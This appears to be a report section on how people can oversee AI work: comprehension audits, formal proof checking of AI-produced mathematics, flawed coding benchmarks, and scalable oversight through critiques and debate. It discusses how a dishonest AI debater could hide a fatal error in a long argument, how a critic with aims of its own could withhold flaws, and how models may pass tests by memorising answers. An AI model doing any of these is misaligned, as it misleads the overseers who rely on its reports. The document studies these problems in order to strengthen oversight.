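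The audit covers the understanding of the team as a whole, so each important question needs only one person who can answer it. How detailed the answer must be depends on the subject. The right-hand column applies the three levels to the filter.

| Required understanding | Subjects | A question about the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Deep | Design, how the code behaves, how the team reached its decisions | How does the filter score a document, and how many filters did the agent try? |
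| Familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results | Where does the two-point gain come from, and did any test go badly? |
| Limited | The inside of the model and the root causes of its behaviour | Why does text with numbered steps change how a model reasons? |

The auditors give each team one of three grades. A team passes if its understanding is acceptable in every area they examined. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline to improve, if it has a gap in a less critical area or if an expert has recently left. It fails if it has even one critical gap.

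After a failure, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the team has fixed the problem and the auditors have checked the fix. If a unit keeps failing, it loses its permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases and add safeguards. Teams can appeal, but the restrictions stay in place during an appeal. Failures are not supposed to hurt individuals' performance reviews, because people who fear punishment have more reason to hide what they don't know.

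Bodkin and colleagues give an invented example of a failure, drafted by an AI model. A team has built a tool that tries many ways of training a model and automatically passes the best result to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says that the tool excludes any run that stops early. When an auditor asks to see where it does this, a colleague finds that the tool instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the finished runs. An unfinished run could therefore beat a finished one on tests that were never run on it. The team fails because nobody in the room knows whether this has happened, even though people had reviewed every change to the tool.

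In their other example, an engineer got a strange test result, reran the test and reported only the second run. When questioned, he admits he can't justify ignoring the first. He passes because he understands what he did and what was wrong with it, and the auditors only recommend more rigour. By the same standard, a team that knew the filter was the best of 300, and that the gain might be luck, could pass an audit of it. The audit would establish that the team knew this, but someone else would have to decide whether to use the filter.

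### What a sample of audits can detect

Auditors can examine only a small part of a company's work. If a fraction p of all contributions would fail an audit, and auditors choose n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fraction p of contributions would fail an audit, the chance that n randomly chosen contributions all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 10%, 44 audits have a 99% chance (1 − 0.9⁴⁴) of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same probability takes 17 audits when p is 25% and 90 when p is 5%.

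The formula doesn't include the total number of contributions. As long as auditors examine only a small fraction of them, 44 audits are about as informative at a company that makes 1,000 contributions a year as at one that makes 100,000. This is the main advantage of sampling over reading everything, since the amount to read grows with every agent the company adds.

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they miss half, the chance of finding one in 44 audits falls from 99% to about 90%. Finding one failure is also weak evidence of how common failures are. Even if only 2% of contributions would fail, the company would have about a 59% chance of finding at least one in 44 audits. It would need to look at how many teams failed, and how badly, before concluding that it had a general problem.

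Random audits are also a poor way to find a rare mistake. If one contribution in 1,000 would fail, 44 audits have only about a 4% chance of finding one, and a single mistake can do great damage. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed faulty code in 2012. In 45 minutes the code sent more than four million orders to the market, and the firm lost over $460 million. Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits mainly to detect a general loss of understanding. To find rarer failures, they want auditors to choose some contributions that are especially important or that people seem to have paid little attention to.

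### Objections to the audits

Nobody fully understands why large models behave as they do, so every team might fail a demanding audit. Bodkin and colleagues answer that teams don't have to know more about deep learning than the field does, which is why the audits require only limited understanding of a model's internals. This makes the audits feasible, but it leaves out some of what an overseer most wants to know. A team could pass without knowing why text with numbered steps improves a model, or whether the improvement will carry over to a much larger one.

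Teams might also cram. To prevent this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, unexpected follow-up questions and written records that show what the team understood when it approved the work. They also hope that teams will have less reason to cheat if nobody punishes individuals for failing. These measures might not be enough if a good AI tutor can explain a contribution to the team in an afternoon. A team that crams successfully at least understands its work, but the greater danger is that it learns only enough to get through the meeting. Expecting an audit could also make people more careful beforehand. Mosier and colleagues (1996) found that people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less to automation.

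Competitive pressure is harder to deal with, because a failed audit stops a release, and that hurts a company most when a rival is about to overtake it. Bodkin and colleagues propose independent auditors, public reports and eventually laws that bind all competitors. They also argue that companies have their own reasons not to lose track of what they are building. Auditors would need the kind of access employees have, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to give independent evaluators. But neither promised to let the evaluators test whether its staff understand their work. Without a law, a company that found the audits too slow could weaken or stop them.

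No laboratory had tried comprehension audits when Bodkin and colleagues proposed them in October 2026. They suggest a three-month pilot with two auditors and at least 22 audits, enough for a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if 10% of contributions would fail. The pilot would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's staff time. A failed audit would not stop a release during the pilot. If no team failed, the company still wouldn't know whether its people understood their work or the auditors had asked the wrong questions.

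## Judging results without understanding how they were reached

Suppose an AI system claims that 8,051 is the product of 83 and 97. Anyone can check this with one multiplication. Finding the two numbers takes longer, because someone who divided 8,051 by each prime number in turn wouldn't succeed until the 23rd, 83. The gap between checking and finding grows quickly as the number gets larger. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in far less than a second, but nobody knows how to recover them from their product in a reasonable time with today's computers.

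Multiplying the factors also gives the same result whether the system guessed them, copied them or found them by a method no person could follow. This is the best argument that people don't need to understand how advanced AI systems decide. A check that rejects every wrong answer works however strange the system's method or bad its motives.

A check like this also removes the problem of luck that came with choosing the best of 300 filters. Multiplying 83 by 97 always gives 8,051, so the answer is just as correct after 300 failed attempts as on the first try.

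But many claims have no quick check. Suppose an AI system must schedule a company's training runs under hundreds of rules about who can use which machines. If it proposes a schedule, someone can check it against each rule. If it reports that no schedule satisfies them all, that claim covers every possible schedule, and no known kind of short proof works for all such claims. Similarly, someone can directly check the claim that the data filter raises the score, but the claim that it discards nothing important covers every document it discards. Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge, is one attempt to make such claims checkable.

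### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians can make even claims about infinitely many cases checkable, by proving them. A formal proof is a proof in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. Most of the recent AI work uses a language called Lean. Here is a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, with the reason for each step:

1. The numbers are 2a and 2b, where a and b are whole numbers (definition of "even").
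2. Their sum is 2a + 2b (addition).
3. 2a + 2b = 2(a + b) (distributive law).
4. The sum is therefore twice a whole number, so it is even (definition of "even").

Lean has a small program, the kernel, which checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. If the third line had ended in 2(a + b) + 1, the kernel would have rejected the proof. People have to trust the kernel, but not the person or AI system that wrote the proof. Because the kernel is small, experts can inspect it and write a second checker to compare with it. People also have to make sure that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions or leave a gap marked "to be filled in later". Lean permits both but reports them.

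Formal proofs were rare in research until recently because they took so much work. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) calls producing them extremely tedious and notes that AI-generated results now often come with a formal proof.

### The proof that mathematicians accepted before they understood it

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. A famous problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that such a breakdown can happen. A group of about 10,000 agents sent 2.7 million messages and found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then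 spent another 17 hours writing and verifying the Lean version of the proof.

People can check this proof without reading 2.7 million messages. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that the Lean code compiled as expected and that few mathematicians believe the proof is wrong. But Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said that the 166-page written version "doesn't teach us much" as it stands, because it doesn't show which parts are important and which are routine. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

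The Clay Mathematics Institute more cautiously wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled". Still, within two weeks many experts were confident in a proof from which they had learned very little. Someone who only wanted to know whether the theorem was true had most of what they needed.

### Results without a formal proof

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model, on 372 groups of problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* promised formal proofs for "many" of the results. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a formal proof.

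OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. Accounts differ on whether outside experts or OpenAI's own audit found the error. A complete formal proof can't contain a mistake like that. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, changing proofs, hypotheses, citations and statements of results.

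Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a formal proof. Months earlier, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) had acknowledged that proofs of this kind are hard to verify without expert review. Expert review is slow, and some manuscripts are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

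The number of failed attempts matters again for these results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. Suppose it failed on 3,600, and in 2% of those failures it wrote a wrong proof that fooled whoever selected the results. The collection would contain 72 false results. The 2% is invented, but the example shows why Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model couldn't solve. That list would help people judge how far to trust the unformalised proofs, though it would make no difference for the formal ones.

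### What has happened since October

The gap between checking a result and understanding it has widened. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of another Millennium problem, which asks whether Yang–Mills theory, a basis of particle physics, is mathematically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists checked whether the Lean version of the proof, about a million lines long, corresponded to the actual problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied. They also wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary language, which OpenAI had not yet released when Mint reported this.

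Ten days later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Claude, which supplied key steps that he admits he doesn't yet fully understand. The formal proof is about 17 million lines long. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its main library certified it (IBTimes Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

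Mathematicians disagree more about whether this was a good way to do mathematics than about whether the proof is correct. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, James Maynard of Oxford is 98% or 99% certain that the proof is correct, but he had wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. Brian Conrad of Stanford found it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, but wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things".

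How much the missing understanding matters depends on what people want the proof for. Many published theorems assume that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* points out that a proof establishes all of them. For that purpose, a proof with 17 million unread lines works as well as a short, elegant one. But mathematicians also hoped for new ideas to use on other problems, and they can't get those from knowing that a kernel accepted the proof.

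### Whether the theorem says what people meant

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to check that this is the statement people care about. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone writes this in Lean but forgets to require that x, y and z be positive, an AI system asked to settle it could prove this version false, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The kernel would accept the proof because it is correct for the statement as written, even though that statement is not Fermat's Last Theorem.

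Checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof, but it still takes expertise. The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, has its own statement of it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that statement. For Yang–Mills, five physicists had to judge whether the formal statement captured the problem.

Even a correct formal statement may not be the one people most wanted to settle. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official problem allows this, but *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that many mathematicians regard the version without one as the real problem. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed a proof of that version on 20 November. When Hindustan Times reported the claim, nobody outside their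 team had checked the proof, and they had not released a numerical calculation it depends on.

A kernel also can't check whether a theorem was worth proving, so a system could pass every check while proving only useless theorems. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), which discusses an earlier batch of OpenAI's results, treats a theorem's worth as a separate question from whether its proof is valid.

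### Trusting a system because of its record

Most decisions have no equivalent of a kernel, but people sometimes accept a system's answers because its earlier answers turned out well. Chess players do this with programs whose moves they can't explain. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* begins with this example and asks whether people will give AI scientists the same authority.

A track record is stronger evidence when it contains more outcomes. If an agent has made 300 proposals and all of them worked, an overseer can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of such a record. But the company in the filter case may train only three large models a year. An agent whose proposals failed 63% of the time would still have about a 5% chance (0.37³) of succeeding all three times.

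Both calculations assume that future proposals resemble past ones. An agent with a good record on data filters may be poor at designing new training methods. Waiting for more outcomes doesn't help much if the company replaces the agent every few months, because by the time a large model has been in use long enough to judge the filter, the record belongs to an older agent. A record also includes only the outcomes people notice, so a filter that harmed some users will count as a success if no one ever finds out.

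### Discoveries that people can't follow

*The Legibility Problem* is mainly about what happens when AI systems make discoveries using concepts that don't correspond to human ones. The essay argues that this would differ from earlier uses of opaque computer methods, because until now people have still decided which questions to study. The main risk it describes is that useful discoveries will go unused because no institution can interpret or apply the mass of AI-generated output that contains them.

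The essay claims that people can't deploy discoveries they can't interpret, but its own example of metformin partly counts against this. Millions of people have taken this diabetes drug over more than 70 years, although scientists still don't fully know how it works. Doctors can prescribe it because trials showed what it does. People could run those trials without knowing the mechanism, but they had to understand what the substance was, what it was supposed to treat and what would count as an improvement.

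This suggests a more limited version of the essay's claim. People can use a discovery without knowing why it works if they understand it well enough to design a test and interpret the outcome. A drug usually meets this condition. A proposal to reorganise a whole field around new concepts might not, because people might not know what to measure. The essay opposes slowing down and instead proposes building AI systems that specialise in explaining discoveries, along with databases in which people can question them. But an explanation can be wrong or misleading, so people would still need some way to check it.

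### Reviewing the requirements instead of the code

The requirements that code is supposed to meet are software's version of the theorem at the top of the file. In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad (2026) proposes that people review those requirements once agents write code faster than anyone can read it. People would approve decisions, such as which trade-offs a project accepts, and contracts, which set out what one part of a program must provide to another. Automatic checks, which he calls gates, would then compare every change to the code with the approved decisions and contracts. This could work because a project has far fewer decisions than changes.

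He supports the proposal with a simple model. Agents make r changes a week, each of which relies on k pieces of written knowledge about the project. Each piece is out of date with probability s. People can read at most c changes a week, and they catch a fraction d of the ones they read that rely on something out of date. The number that escape is

r × [1 − (1 − s)ᵏ] × (1 − ρd)

where ρ, the share of changes that people read, is c/r or 1, whichever is smaller. In one of his illustrations, k is 5, s is 5% and d is 80%, so about 23% of changes rely on something out of date. Suppose a team can read 100 changes a week. If agents make 100, about 4.5 of the bad ones escape. If agents make 1,000, about 208 escape, which is 46 times as many from ten times the work. Gates that check all 1,000 changes and catch 90% of the bad ones would let only about 23 through.

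These numbers are illustrative, and some changes that rely on outdated knowledge will be harmless. Gholinejad reports no measured benefit from his own system, but he has some evidence that written knowledge goes out of date. Of 452 popular public projects, nearly half had a file of instructions for coding agents. In the typical file that named locations within the project, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations couldn't be found, depending on how he counted.

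A gate that relies on an outdated record will approve changes that match that record. More seriously, in the current version of his system, the agent itself performs the gate's review. People can trust Lean's kernel because it checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it, but this gate doesn't have that independence.

Reviewing requirements also works only if people have written down what they want. The company could require the data filter to discard no more than a fifth of all documents and to reduce no language's share of the text by more than a tenth. Even if a program enforced both rules perfectly, the filter could still remove most of the text in a minority dialect, because whoever wrote the rules didn't think of dialects.

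### When the tests are wrong

Most software has no formal proof, so developers rely on tests. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies long used to compare their models. A model must fix a fault in a real program, and it succeeds if the fix passes automatic tests. "Verified" means that software engineers screened the problems by hand.

In February 2026 OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability, as The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up around 16% of the whole benchmark, even though people had already screened it. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems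 during training, so they could have passed by remembering the answers. Epoch AI has since rated the benchmark "Flawed".

Flawed tests can therefore make a model look either worse or better than it is. The company with the new filter could run into both problems. Repeating the run would show whether the two-point gain was luck. But if pages with numbered steps happen to include copies of the test problems, a filter that favours those pages will raise the score on every run by helping the model memorise answers.

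The tests could also be correct and still miss what the filter removed. Suppose one test question in 500 uses the minority dialect. A model that went from answering all of those questions correctly to answering none would lose only 0.2 points. If it gained 2.2 points on the other questions, the report would still show a two-point gain.

Once someone suspects that the model has become worse at the dialect, the company can test this in a day by writing 500 questions in it. The company doesn't have to know why the agent chose the filter or how the model works inside. But someone first has to think to check the dialect, perhaps by reading what the filter discarded, and a filter that removes a fifth of the web discards far more than people can read.

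## Using AI systems to help people judge other AI systems

The filter discards a fifth of the web, which is more than anyone can read, but an AI system could go through all of it. It might report that the filter removed most of the text in a minority dialect, and attach twenty examples. The overseer could confirm this in a few minutes, even if she would never have thought to look for it.

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task, usually with help from other AI systems. One AI system can critique another's work. People can also split a hard question into parts small enough for a person to judge, or have two AI systems debate it in front of a weaker judge.

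### Critiques

Critiques are most useful when a flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The models sometimes invented flaws. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own work was also harder to criticise, so it isn't clear that critics will keep finding flaws as well as models improve.

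Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weak AI judge decide if a stronger model's answer is correct. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge could see the whole task and the proposed answer, so its only disadvantage was that it was less capable. In one pairing, the stronger model could solve 62.5% of the puzzles on its own, and the judge could solve 12.5%.

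The researchers compared the critic with consultancy, in which the model that produced the answer argues for it unopposed. In three of the five pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The gain came mostly from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. There it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critique to read. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

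A single critique gave nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. This helps an overseer with little time, but she needs to know that the critic is better than she is at finding this kind of flaw, and she still has to check its claims. A company could test both the critic and her checking by planting errors in an agent's work, as it might to test its human reviewers. A report of no flaws is harder to interpret, because the critic may have missed a flaw or, if it has aims of its own, withheld it.

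### Splitting a question into parts

Whether the filter discards anything important is too big a question for one person to answer. But people could answer thousands of smaller questions, such as whether a particular page is worth keeping, and a simple rule could combine their answers. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes two versions of this idea. In factored cognition, a person divides a difficult task into subtasks, each small enough for someone to finish in a manageable time. Iterated amplification automates the human judgements and builds on them to handle harder questions.

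Splitting a question into smaller ones doesn't help people find problems that the smaller questions leave out. If no question covers dialects, people can answer thousands of questions correctly and still miss a problem with dialects. Small errors also add up. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 1,000 small answers are all correct, and people get each one right 99.9% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are correct is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

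People can also divide the judging by expertise. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but still be sure that it isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such judgements, without anyone knowing all the correct answers. For each multiple-choice question, they pick one option at random and ask a specialist in that option whether it is correct. Among the questions where the specialist rejects the option, they count how often the AI system avoided it. With K options, the estimated accuracy is

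(K − 1) × share avoided − (K − 2)

With four options, a wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the option the specialist rejected. If a system chooses the rejected option 10% of the time, it is therefore probably wrong about 30% of the time. Because it avoids the rejected option 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. At this accuracy, matching the precision of an estimate from known answers takes nearly four times as many rejections.

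This is a clever way around the limits of individual experts, but it only works if the list of options includes the right one. The overseer also learns how often the system is right, but not whether it is right about the filter.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for training AI systems to give honest answers to questions that people can't judge directly:

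1. Two AI systems see the same question.
2. Each one states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
5. One system's win is the other's loss, and training makes each of them better at winning.

Suppose Alice, one of the systems, recommends the new filter. Bob objects that it removes most of the text in a minority dialect. Alice replies that those pages are nearly all copies of a few articles, and Bob produces three pages that aren't. The judge can settle this by looking at a handful of pages, and Alice loses if she changes the subject. The judge doesn't have to hear about training costs, duplicates or spam, because Bob chose the dialect as his objection.

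A debate therefore follows only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument. The result can still be evidence about the others, because a capable Bob will attack wherever he thinks Alice is weakest. If Bob is a poor critic, Alice's win shows very little.

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this claim as something to test in each setting. If it is true, the best way to win is to tell the truth convincingly, and training should push both systems towards honesty. After training, people could ask a system for an answer without holding a debate.

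### What perfect debaters could prove to a weak judge

Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about the result of a million-line calculation. They agree on the starting numbers, and each line turns the current numbers into new ones by a fixed rule. A judge can check a single line but doesn't have time to check them all.

Alice states what the numbers were after line 500,000. If Bob agrees, their disagreement must arise in the second half. If he disagrees, it must arise in the first half. Alice then states the numbers at the middle of the disputed half, and they continue in the same way.

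| Rounds completed | Lines still in dispute |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 31,250 |
| 10 | about 977 |
| 20 | 1 |

After 20 rounds, Alice and Bob have narrowed their dispute to a single line, where they agree on the numbers before it but not after it. The judge works out that line and declares the winner. If Alice's final result was wrong, her numbers must have gone from right to wrong at some line, and Bob can always lead the judge to it if he knows the correct numbers. If Alice was right, the judge will find that any line she defends is correct. Doubling the number of lines adds only one round, so a trillion lines would take 40.

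Irving and colleagues connect this to computational complexity, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. A computer solves a problem in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The class NP contains problems for which a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, just as it can check a number's factors by multiplying them. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially long. PSPACE includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe it is far larger.

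They show that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom perfectly played debates, of polynomially many steps, give the right answer. If H is the judge's check, q is the question and the x's are the debaters' statements, Alice wins with perfect play when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1

Alice can make an opening statement such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement to make, and so on until the judge accepts her answer. Board games have the same structure. A beginner can't tell whether AlphaZero's move in Go is good, but she can watch two copies of the program finish the game and count the score.

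The result depends on the strong assumptions that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, that the judge applies H without mistakes, and that the question has a definite answer that a procedure of this kind could compute. The judge must also be able to trust the evidence the debaters reveal, since people can't usefully debate the result of a coin toss that only one person saw. The halving method also works only if nothing in the calculation is random. Irving and colleagues call the complexity result an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

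The result does show that limited time alone need not prevent a judge from supervising much larger computations. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures how many bits of a debate the judge must inspect to reach the correct verdict, and concludes that the number can be very small even for complex tasks.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Bob could win the argument about the million lines because he knew the correct numbers at every midpoint. In many other arguments, he would know that the conclusion is false but not which step is wrong.

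In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, on questions about physics. They fixed several weaknesses, such as letting debaters dodge questions or use ambiguous words. But a dishonest debater could often still build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a published number 617 digits long. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors, although nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't say which without knowing something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge for long, because the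 two sides' arguments look so different. In the physics debates, the dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones.

In their method for building such an argument, the liar doesn't need to know where the error is. She picks a smaller claim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if her answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. She argues that this claim supports her answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, she either is defending something true or has accumulated enough false assumptions to prove almost anything.

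Suppose the finished argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 10 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The other 99% of the time she sees 10 correct steps, as she would if the argument were sound. The honest debater can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

Random checks work much better if a false conclusion would require many false steps. If 100 of the 1,000 steps were wrong, checking 10 would reveal at least one error about 65% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe many important decisions have no such argument. An expert may be right to feel 90% sure because of long experience, but unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step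 by step. They expect amplification to have the same limit, since it also relies on breaking large questions into small ones.

### Attempts to fix the problem

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In its protocols, the honest debater can win with only a polynomial amount of work, even if its opponent can do unlimited work. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the task is, so people checking a contract written by an AI system would need to judge only a few sentences, whatever its length.

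However, the debaters must be able to write out reasoning that people could check in full, given enough time. In the argument about the filter, Alice would need to spell out every step behind her recommendation, including whatever she learned from years' worth of training data. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this written reasoning can be far too long to produce, even if the AI system's own calculation is short. Breaking the short calculation into parts would avoid the need to write out the full reasoning, but it would bring back the problem of hidden flaws.

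*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes what the honest debater has to do. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being right. The prover must then choose one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. An honest estimator that suspects one error among 1,000 claims can give each a 99.9% chance of being right without finding the error. If the prover hasn't found the error either, it will struggle to show that any particular estimate is wrong.

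This protocol handles only stable arguments, in which very small changes to the probabilities don't change the conclusion. An argument that needs all 1,000 of its steps to be right isn't stable. If each step has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 37% chance, but at 99.99% per step it has about a 90% chance. No judge can reliably tell 99.9% from 99.99%. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat a false argument, but an honest prover may be unable to establish a true one, so the judge may reject sound work.

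In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (October 2026) propose a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. They point out that prover–estimator debate guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, and that the winning reply to a liar may depend on her strategy in complicated ways. In their version, Alice splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob either disputes one of them or shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses.

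Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17. Bob has about a one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random. With ten independent tries, he would catch her about 94% of the time. But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it. Bob would have to check all 50, so he objects that the argument is too sensitive.

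If Alice's arguments have several levels, Bob's chance of catching her shrinks with each one. If his chance is one in four per level, then over five levels it is 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. About 3,000 repetitions would give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once. This is a lot of judging, but far less than checking all 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, claims at the lowest level of the full argument. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers can do substantially better on such problems.

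They regard the ban on sensitive arguments as natural wherever people have to make uncertain judgements. The ban is sensible for evidence from 99 papers, but it excludes some excellent arguments. It would rule out a mathematical proof with 1,000 essential steps, even though a program like Lean's kernel could check the proof. The problem remains for long arguments about research that depend on every step and that no such program can check.

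All of these guarantees also depend on the judge's answers to the small questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) analyses a person who questions a single model and may carry out a check incorrectly. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person misapplies it. Someone would have to measure both rates for each use.

### Whether debaters can learn to be honest

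*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, November 2026) argued that theorists of debate had been asking the wrong question. They had mostly treated an AI system's advantage over people as computing power, and asked which worst-case problems a debate could settle. Lechner and colleagues doubt that any AI system will solve the hardest cases of such problems. They think its advantage will more likely come from what it has learned about the world, as when AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins. Training may also fail to find an honest strategy, even if that strategy would always win.

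They therefore model debate as a learning problem. The debaters face a series of questions and see only the judge's verdicts, never the correct answers. In one example, opposed debaters can go on getting half of the questions wrong indefinitely, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. The opposed debaters have no reason to make the arguments that reveal the most about the truth.

The judge's mistakes also cause the learner to make more mistakes than they would in ordinary learning. In standard online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers, it can limit the mistakes caused by k false labels to about k, plus a smaller amount. In some debate problems, a learner that would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge makes a number proportional to k × d after k wrong verdicts, and its error rate may never fall as low as the judge's.

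Lechner and colleagues are right that a winning strategy is of little use if training can't find it. But they constructed these examples to prove that such failures are possible, so the examples don't show how common the failures are. Cooperation helps only if both systems are trying to find the truth, and people proposed debate partly because they couldn't assume this. The shift from computation to learning also doesn't remove the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano found in debates between people.

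### Judges who lack information and judges who lack ability

Experiments on debate handicap the judge in two different ways. Some hide information from her that the debaters can see, and others show her everything but give her a task that is too hard for her. An overseer who has no time to read a 20,000-page log has the first handicap, and a debater can help her by quoting the right page. An overseer of a system more capable than she is may have the second, because she might read the right page and still not understand it.

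In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues hid most of an image from the judge, a simple program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels chosen by two debaters. With six pixels, debate raised the program's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. In 2024, Khan and colleagues used AI debaters who could quote from a story that the judge could not read. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped judges more than consultancy did, but the advantage shrank when judges could see the text. Some of the benefit had apparently come from finding the relevant passage.

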